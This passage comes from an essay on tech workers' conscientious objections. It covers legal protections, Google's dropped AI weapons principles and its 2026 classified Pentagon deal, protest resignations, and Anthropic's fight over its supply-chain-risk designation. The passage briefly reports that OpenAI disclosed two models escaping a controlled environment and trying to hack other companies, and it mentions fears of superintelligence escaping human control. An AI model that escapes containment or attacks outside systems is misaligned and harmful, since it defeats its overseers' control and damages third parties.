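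However, the EEOC does not protect personal preferences or political and economic views, so two engineers can refuse the same task and have different rights. The Buddhist engineer first objected to weapons because of his faith, but later said that anyone who paid attention to recent wars could reach the same conclusion without that faith. His first reason would probably count as religious. An employer could call the second political, although the engineer might reply that it was a moral belief he held just as deeply. Seyfarth advises employers to treat a request made for both religious and secular reasons as religious, which would favour both him and Maus.

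Like the arrangement for Francine, an exemption protects a person's conscience without changing what the employer does. Durman may still have to attend meetings about AI and work with colleagues who use it, and the university may review the exemption if his job changes.

Employers will probably find it easier to prove hardship when an employee objects to the main part of their job. An employer can easily let a grants administrator write without AI, but a company that sells drone software has less reason to keep an engineer who will not work on drones. What counts as the main part of a job may also change. The legal scholar Whittney Barth says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) that uses of AI which now seem inconceivable may be real within six months.

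Neither exemption sets a legal precedent, since both employers agreed without going to court. The closest case to reach a jury involved an evangelical Christian who refused to use his employer's hand scanner because he associated it with the "Mark of the Beast" in the Book of Revelation. The National Law Review reports that he won nearly $600,000. The employer had refused him a keypad that it already provided to workers with hand injuries, so it would have struggled to argue that the adjustment was too expensive. Few engineers who object to a product will be able to point to an alternative that their employer already offers to others.

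### Refusing a task and reporting a danger

An engineer whose objection is not based on religion or a comparable moral belief has less protection. In almost all of the United States, a private employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. Courts in many states make an exception for employees who refuse to break the law. This exception might have helped the consultant who was asked to do something illegal. It would have helped the insurance consultant only if the rounding was unlawful, and an engineer at a licensed payday lender could hardly use it.

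The National Labor Relations Act gives some protection to employees who act together to improve their working conditions. The law firm Stinson notes that it could cover employees who discuss or express concerns about the use of AI in their workplace. Engineers who jointly object to their employer tracking its staff would have a good claim, but their claim would be weaker if they objected to selling a tracking system to another company, because the people harmed would work there instead.

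Reporting a danger is legally different from refusing to work on it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that the United States has no single federal law for whistleblowers. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a law. In the private sector, federal protection mostly depends on the kind of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's goes further. One of the engineers in Widder and colleagues' study planned to collect documents for the FBI about a system he expected to break the rules, but did not go through with it. He would have had much less protection if the system had been dangerous but legal.

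California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, protects some safety warnings, but Sayidali and colleagues say the danger must be "catastrophic", which they put at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A warning that a system would kill ten people would not meet this standard. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes late amendments that left the law covering fewer employees than its supporters had wanted.

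The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to people who work on AI in private companies. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. Many of the people Widder and colleagues interviewed were contractors, so the amendment would matter to people like them, but only if they worked on AI.

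Employers can also discourage warnings through contracts. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he would not sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreement.

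## AI company staff and military contracts, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, Google staff persuaded the company to rule out work on weapons, but less than seven years later it removed the rule. People who had joined or stayed at Google partly because of that rule then had to decide what to do. Most engineers who objected to their work, by contrast, wanted an employer to accept a limit it had never had.

### Google's limits, 2018 to 2025

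In early 2018 Google employees learned that the company was working on Project Maven, in which the US Department of Defense used AI to analyse drone video. Thousands signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. Fortune's *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (2018) covered the protest in May. In June Google decided not to renew the contract, and a few days later it published principles for its work on AI.

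Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications that the company would not pursue. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes its promises not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, credits the principles with the company's decision later that year to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract.

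According to Turner, Google bought DeepMind in 2014 on the explicit promise that nobody would use the laboratory's AI for military purposes. In 2018, DeepMind and its founders signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Jeff Dean, now Google's former chief scientist, also signed it.

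On 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote a post announcing Google's revised principles. The revision dropped the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance, and Google would instead consider whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Hassabis later told staff that nothing had changed about the principles. He may have meant, perhaps correctly, that Google would usually make the same decisions as before. Even so, engineers who refuse to work on weapons can no longer be sure before joining that Google won't ask them to, and have to trust executives to weigh each contract well.

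### The 2026 agreement

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their products. On 28 April *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The article was a Reuters story based on a report in The Information, a technology news site, which cited one person familiar with the matter.

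According to excerpts printed by The Jerusalem Post, Google and the government agreed that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the reported terms gave Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and Google had to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asked. Reuters could not verify the report, so judgements about the terms depend heavily on one leak.

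If the wording is accurate, the limits are weak. In a contract, "should not" usually states an expectation, while a firm duty would normally call for "shall not" or "will not". It is also unclear who decides what oversight is appropriate, though the clause about vetoes suggests that Google does not. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI both said they had the same red lines, which excluded AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Even if both companies are sincere, they may have no power to enforce those limits.

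Hours before news broke of Google's classified AI deal with the Pentagon, more than 560 employees published a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse this kind of work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The number of signatories soon passed 600. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, then defended the contract to staff (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*).

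The 2018 protest had many more signatures, but the circumstances had also changed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms by early May 2026. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was the only large AI developer to refuse, and the government had punished it. Google could give up Project Maven in 2018 without fearing similar punishment.

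Staff in 2018 also knew what they were protesting against. An agreement that covers any lawful purpose does not require anyone to tell Google about a particular use. Turner suspects the software runs on servers inside secure military data centres with no connection to Google's own. Makers of general-purpose components often say they cannot know what customers do with them, but on this account Google agreed to terms under which it would not be told.

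The earlier protest did have one lasting effect. In March 2026, The New York Times reported, in an article Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract after staff objected. Google also seems to have kept some ability to refuse contracts, since it stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Turner accepts that this is good, but points out that such a review can only work if the reviewers know what the customer wants to do.

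### Turner's campaign inside Google

Turner's objections began with immigration enforcement. In January 2026 federal officers shot and killed two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the officers' department. He wanted the company to stop. The following month the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, and he began trying to prevent a similar deal at Google.

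He thought Google could reasonably do some military work, such as helping with missile defence. He objected to AI that chose targets without human control or built profiles of people who were not under any specific suspicion, and he wanted the contract to include a binding ban on both. He signed the letter against all classified work, although he did not think it drew the line in the right place.

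Turner guessed that Google would not care if a hundred research engineers resigned, but would care a great deal about losing a few people it could not replace. His best hope of influencing the company was Dean, one of its first employees, who had helped lead work on its Gemini models, signed the 2018 pledge and publicly criticised the immigration authorities. Turner avoided depending on a large group of senior staff because Pichai might have offered some of them retention bonuses until the group fell apart. One of the software engineers in Widder and colleagues' study preferred joint ultimatums, which may suit employees who are easier to replace than Dean.

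He tried almost every internal step available to him:

- In February he emailed Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google's cloud business about the immigration contracts. None of them replied.
- He posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel asking Google to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues responded with a heart, and he privately invited them to sign a petition to Dean, which gathered about 250 names.
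- In March he encouraged colleagues, including Dean, to sign a court filing by outside experts in support of Anthropic. Dean did so.
- He used his holiday to draft 25 pages of contract terms, with a review body that would advise on government contracts. He gave Google's cloud business two of its seven seats and limited any delay to ten days. He proposed this to Dean over lunch, but Dean did not take up the idea.
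- On 1 April he wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the draft. They never gave him an answer.

Senior managers had assured him that Google would not sign. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought it would, but the memo seems to have persuaded few of them. He found out about the agreement late at night from a group chat. "When Google signed, I just couldn't do any more work," he writes. He left without another job, though he thinks he would have stayed a few more months if Google had refused.

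We have only Turner's side of most of this. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because he would expect such a threat to produce at least one binding clause. But Dean may have pressed Pichai and failed. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, so the most Dean could have achieved was Google walking away from the deal.

Turner had learned from his professional role how far his objections ought to go. He thought a "responsible" research scientist with an ethical concern would post something online and send a worried message to a manager, but would not write to chief executives out of the blue. As far as we know, no rule at Google forbade it, and Hassabis answered when Turner wrote to him. Turner says that anger over the shootings made him go further than he otherwise would have. He kept a reminder on his phone that showed him a picture of Pretti.

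He also looked for support outside the company. At a conference in Paris in February, he asked the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI to back Anthropic publicly. Its leaders promised a vote of members, and a show of hands in the hall was almost unanimously in favour of a statement. According to Turner, the association never held the vote or issued a statement. One reason it gave him was that Anthropic had already stood firm by itself. A professional body might have let individual objectors appeal to more than their own consciences, as doctors can appeal to medical ethics, but this one was new and had no formal power over its members' employers.

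### Other resignations

René Mayrhofer joined Google in 2017, worked on Android security, and announced his resignation in June 2026. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has 'Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026) quotes his farewell note, in which he described himself as a pacifist who had decided long ago not to work for armed forces engaged in offensive warfare. He considered strictly defensive action "somewhat different". He also complained that Google had abandoned its climate goals and that top managers now made such decisions without internal debate.

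Mayrhofer's boundary came from a belief he held before these events. Google's agreement crossed it, even though he himself worked on phone security. He agreed to stay until the end of August to hand over his projects, but immediately stopped working on any AI system that the agreement might cover. This kept him out of work he thought wrong and spared his colleagues an abrupt departure.

Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI that could route electricity more efficiently. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she began to question her place there as she learned about Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. The day after Google's agreement with the Pentagon became public, she stopped work by combining sick leave with holiday. She resigned in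 October, nearly six months later, and urged her colleagues in a letter to "stay human".

Her letter went well beyond military contracts. She had once believed that AI could help to cut carbon emissions and protect ecosystems, but she no longer thought that the general-purpose AI that companies were racing to build would do more good than harm. A better contract with the Pentagon would have removed only some of her reasons for leaving. Power grids have little to do with warfare, so she was also objecting to the company as a whole.

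Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over the contract that the company had signed with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic refused to allow unconditional military use. Landymore's *Open Season* quotes her as saying that "AI has an important role in national security", but that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and lethal weapons that act without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She thought the company had rushed its announcement before defining the safeguards. Space War reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would change the contract to exclude domestic surveillance of Americans.

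The four people disagreed about how much military work is acceptable. Kalinowski supported it in general but objected to how OpenAI had decided on two particular uses. Turner could have accepted a contract with binding limits, and Mayrhofer might have accepted one for strictly defensive purposes. Liguori had come to oppose both military work and the wider race to build AI. To keep them, an employer would have had to make a different change for each, although newspapers can easily describe all four as employees who quit over the Pentagon.

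Dean's departure is harder to interpret. After he left in August 2026, Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had honoured his pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connected the departure with the Pentagon. On the same day, Google announced that Hassabis would step down as DeepMind's chief executive and become chairman. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes many other troubles at the laboratory. Someone who leaves without giving a reason may be keeping a promise, tired, or starting something new, so colleagues can learn little about the employer's limits from the departure.

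Few people seem to have resigned over the agreement. More than 600 had signed the letter, but in July Turner knew of only one other person, Mayrhofer, who had left because of it. Others may have left quietly, and some signatories may still have been looking for another job.

### Those who objected and stayed

Some staff who opposed the agreement tried to change the company from within. DeepMind employees in London voted to join a union, partly because of the military contracts. One worker told Nolan (2026) that staff had never had very direct leverage over such projects, and had instead pointed out problems and made controversial projects more troublesome until the company no longer thought them worthwhile. On this view, an employee who stays and complains can have more influence than one who leaves, because the company has to keep dealing with the complaint.

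In May, Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that Google had declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but had agreed to talks through a public mediation body. Google's spokesperson described the request as one to bargain over pay, hours and holiday. If a union could bargain only over these, recognition would not give staff a formal say in whom Google sells to, though it might still give objectors some protection and a way to find one another.

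Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, said publicly that he was "ashamed" of the agreement. He was still there when Turner's essay came out in July, and he argued in his own essay that staff should not have to rely on trust in their leaders. Turner also mentions an unnamed senior person who worked hard to stop the deal. Both had much the same view of the contract as those who left.

Hassabis defended staying at Google by saying it gave him a say in decisions. He had once tried to separate DeepMind from Google under a partly independent board, but Pichai refused. By Turner's account, this convinced Hassabis that formal structures matter less than having trustworthy people involved, because a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch".

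Turner has two objections to this. He doubts that the seat has achieved anything, since the agreement was about as clear a test as one can imagine and included no binding concession to staff who raised ethical concerns. He also thinks that someone with such a seat faces the same pressures as a board, and is further tempted by shares in the company, friendships and a self-image tied to the firm.

The first objection is strong but not conclusive. Insiders may prevent things that outsiders never hear about, and someone with influence may have been behind the decision to drop the drone bid. Turner's campaign also needed insiders. Pentagon officials hesitated over Google partly because its researchers had signed the court filing, and he had recruited eight of the 18 signatories from DeepMind. But insiders can always claim to have prevented something worse. The claim would be more convincing if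 they said in advance what outcome would show that their influence had failed.

Turner asks how people who signed the 2018 pledge not to support autonomous weapons can keep building AI for a customer that wants such weapons and has agreed to no firm limit. A signatory could reply that failing to prohibit a use is different from supporting it. That reply works for a supplier who doesn't know what the customer intends, but it is weaker here because the Pentagon was openly seeking money for autonomous weapons and the signatories were improving the models it would use. Turner thinks they should explain publicly why staying is consistent with the pledge, admit that they no longer hold to it, or leave. He adds that if they stay silent, other people will have less reason to believe their next promise.

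### The case for working with the military

Many people in technology have no objection to military work. Nearly half of the students whom Abdalla and colleagues surveyed were not concerned about it at all, and the 600 signatories of the letter were a small fraction of Google's workforce. However, not signing the letter is weak evidence of approval, since some employees may have objected but feared the consequences.

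Older surveys of people already working in AI also found less hostility than the Maven protest might suggest. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed AI professionals at American companies for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Most felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, and they were more willing if a project had a humanitarian purpose. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer. In Bowne's view, slow and inflexible contracting was among the main obstacles. Bowne was serving in the US armed forces at the time, and business leaders may think differently from engineers.

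Respondents in both studies were considering military work in general, before the Pentagon began insisting that contracts allow any lawful use. Someone who was happy to build a disaster relief system for the military in 2020 could refuse the 2026 terms without contradicting themselves.

The main moral argument for the work is that democracies need to defend themselves. Private companies make the best AI, so if they refuse to supply it, democracies will be weaker than rivals whose companies cannot refuse. Bowne gives the example of Ukraine, which used small drones and other modern technology to defend itself against a much stronger invader. Hassabis similarly argued that Google had to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* reports that a Google spokesperson told The New York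 Times the company was "proud" to be among those supporting national security.

This is a good reason to reject Mayrhofer's view or Liguori's. Someone who admires Ukraine's defence can hardly think that nobody should build what it depended on, and even Mayrhofer distinguished defence from attack. But the argument is a weaker justification for the particular terms Google accepted. Turner grants for the sake of argument that the United States must have autonomous weapons to resist its rivals, and replies that Google could still have agreed to some uses and excluded others. Monitoring a country's own citizens, in particular, does little to defend them against a foreign army.

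The Pentagon would not have agreed to exclude anything, so Google may have had to either accept the terms or lose the contract. A supporter could add that xAI would have supplied the technology anyway. Students made the same replaceability argument about jobs, and it has the same weakness here, because Google's decision could have influenced what others did. Turner thinks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might have resisted together if Google had shown some independence earlier, though he cannot show that they would have succeeded.

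Supporters can also ask why a company, or a group of its engineers, should decide how an elected government uses its weapons, since voters can remove the government but not a research scientist. Linda Keen, the nuclear regulator, could leave the wider questions to Parliament, but legislators in the United States had not settled the equivalent questions about military AI. In April Axios described Congress as stalled, although some outside groups hoped to add safeguards to the annual defence bill. Turner also points out that surveillance laws predate AI that can analyse everyone's data at once. Allowing "any lawful purpose" therefore permits uses that no legislature has considered, so an engineer who objects to those uses is not overriding a legislature's decision.

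### When the employer sets the limit

At Anthropic, the conflict was between the company and its customer, the Pentagon. Their contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon set a Friday deadline for the company to remove these limits. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label normally used when buying from a company could endanger national security. Fortune reported that the military and its contractors had six months to stop using Anthropic's products. Turner writes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first claimed that contractors could not use Claude for any purpose, but later said this applied only to their military work.

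The Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged both in court, with mixed results. By July a federal judge had called the Pentagon's action "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for constitutionally protected speech, as quoted by Turner. In August a federal court in California ruled one of the designations unconstitutional for this reason, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The law firm writes that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security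 risk, and that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

An employee who shared Anthropic's two limits did not have to choose between conscience and job, at least on this question. This was partly because Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over its approach to safety, and people who agreed with them were more likely to apply. The company's position also helped people elsewhere, such as Turner, who could tell colleagues that refusal was possible because a competitor had done it. Researchers at Google and OpenAI identified with a standard for their field strongly enough to back a rival, and signed the court filing supporting Anthropic. Microsoft also made a filing, while Google did not.

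Mayrhofer and Liguori would probably have objected to working at Anthropic despite its limits, because the company was willing to supply the armed forces for other purposes. Kalinowski and Turner had boundaries much closer to the company's, but even they might have worried about enforcement, because a supplier with written limits may not know what happens on a classified network. Turner notes that Anthropic's chief executive still did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

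An employer's limit can also change, as Google's did. Staff who rely on it depend on the company's current leaders being willing to keep it and able to withstand the consequences. Anthropic kept its position under severe pressure, which is better evidence of commitment than any published principle. But an employee with a firm boundary still needs to know what they would do if the company dropped its limit.

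### The pace of AI development

Some AI company staff object more to how fast their employers are developing AI than to any particular customer. In July 2026 workers at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed an open letter urging the US government to slow AI development. WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) reports that they wanted to give work on safety and security time to keep up. The signatories included vice-presidents at Meta and Google. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped a controlled environment and tried to hack other companies.

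Nearly 1,400 people signed the July letter, more than twice as many as had signed the letter against Google's military work. The difference is weak evidence of which problem worries people more, since staff at many companies could sign the July letter. It was also easier to sign. Those who signed the Google letter were asking an employer to give up a contract. In July, staff were asking the government to slow down the whole industry, which would harm their own company less because its competitors would have to slow down too. Some executives agreed and could sign without criticising their employer.

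In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic over the same danger. He wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over, according to KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*. He accused them of racing towards superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) and gambling with other people's lives.

Evan Hubinger, a more senior researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him that people there believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at less than 10% over the next decade and said that Anthropic, despite its good intentions, had no plan for keeping superintelligence from escaping human control. He later clarified that the company considered current AI very unlikely to gain such power. Hubinger was still working there. Anthropic responded that it had always been open about the risks and built its models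 with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

Employees rarely resign over a danger that their employer openly acknowledges. Francine and the insurance consultant had to persuade people who did not see a problem or did not care about it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that he expected something to go wrong with someone's AI system, and OpenAI's chief scientist had warned that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor them. Coxon and his employer shared much of this worry but disagreed about whether a company that has it should keep building AI.

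### Why the same worry leads some to leave and others to stay

One explanation is that people who share a worry can object to different things. Mayrhofer said that harming people was "not something that I can or will be involved with". He objected to his own part in the harm, so no amount of influence inside Google would have made staying acceptable. Like George, the chemist in Williams's example, he had a commitment that did not depend on what someone else would do in his place.

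Other people care mainly about what will happen to the world. They have to compare what they could achieve inside the company with what they could achieve outside, and they can reach opposite answers without disagreeing about ethics. A safety researcher who thinks a competitor would build dangerous AI anyway may believe they can best reduce the danger by working at a company that is building it. A colleague who thinks each leading company makes the others go faster may believe the same job helps cause the danger. Coxon's accusation that companies are racing suggests the second view.

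Turner had reasons of both kinds, but their relative weight changed. While he thought he could still stop the agreement, he could justify working at a company whose conduct he disliked as a way to change that conduct. Once Google had signed, that attempt had failed, and he was left with only his own part in the company's work. Software engineers in Widder and colleagues' study often moved from objecting to leaving in the same way. Liguori stopped work as soon as she heard about the agreement but took months longer to resign, so a person can reach a boundary well before leaving over it.

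A person's daily work probably matters too. An engineer who trains more capable models directly speeds up AI development, while one who looks for ways models could deceive people can see the job as part of the solution. That view can be too comfortable, because safety work also makes a model easier to sell. At Google, Mayrhofer worked on phone security and Liguori on power grids, but both still felt responsible for the company's military contracts.

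Leaving is also harder for some people than for others. Turner had no job to go to when he wrote his essay, and he thought Dean was in a position to leave because every technology company would have wanted to hire him. Immigration status, family and savings will have influenced other people's decisions, as they did for the software engineers. We know much less about people who stay, because they rarely publish their reasons, while those who resign in protest often do. An outsider can't tell an employee who keeps quiet to protect a visa from one who sincerely believes in changing the company from within.

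Deciding in advance what would make them leave may help people avoid gradually accepting more than they intended. Turner describes a principle as something people commit to early "so that you can't talk yourself out of it later". The 2018 pledge was such a commitment, but its signatories could still disagree about whether Google's agreement had broken it. They had promised not to support autonomous weapons, but had not said whether that included selling a general-purpose model to an army that might use it in one. A promise to resign if the company sold AI to the military without a binding ban on such weapons would have left much less to interpret.
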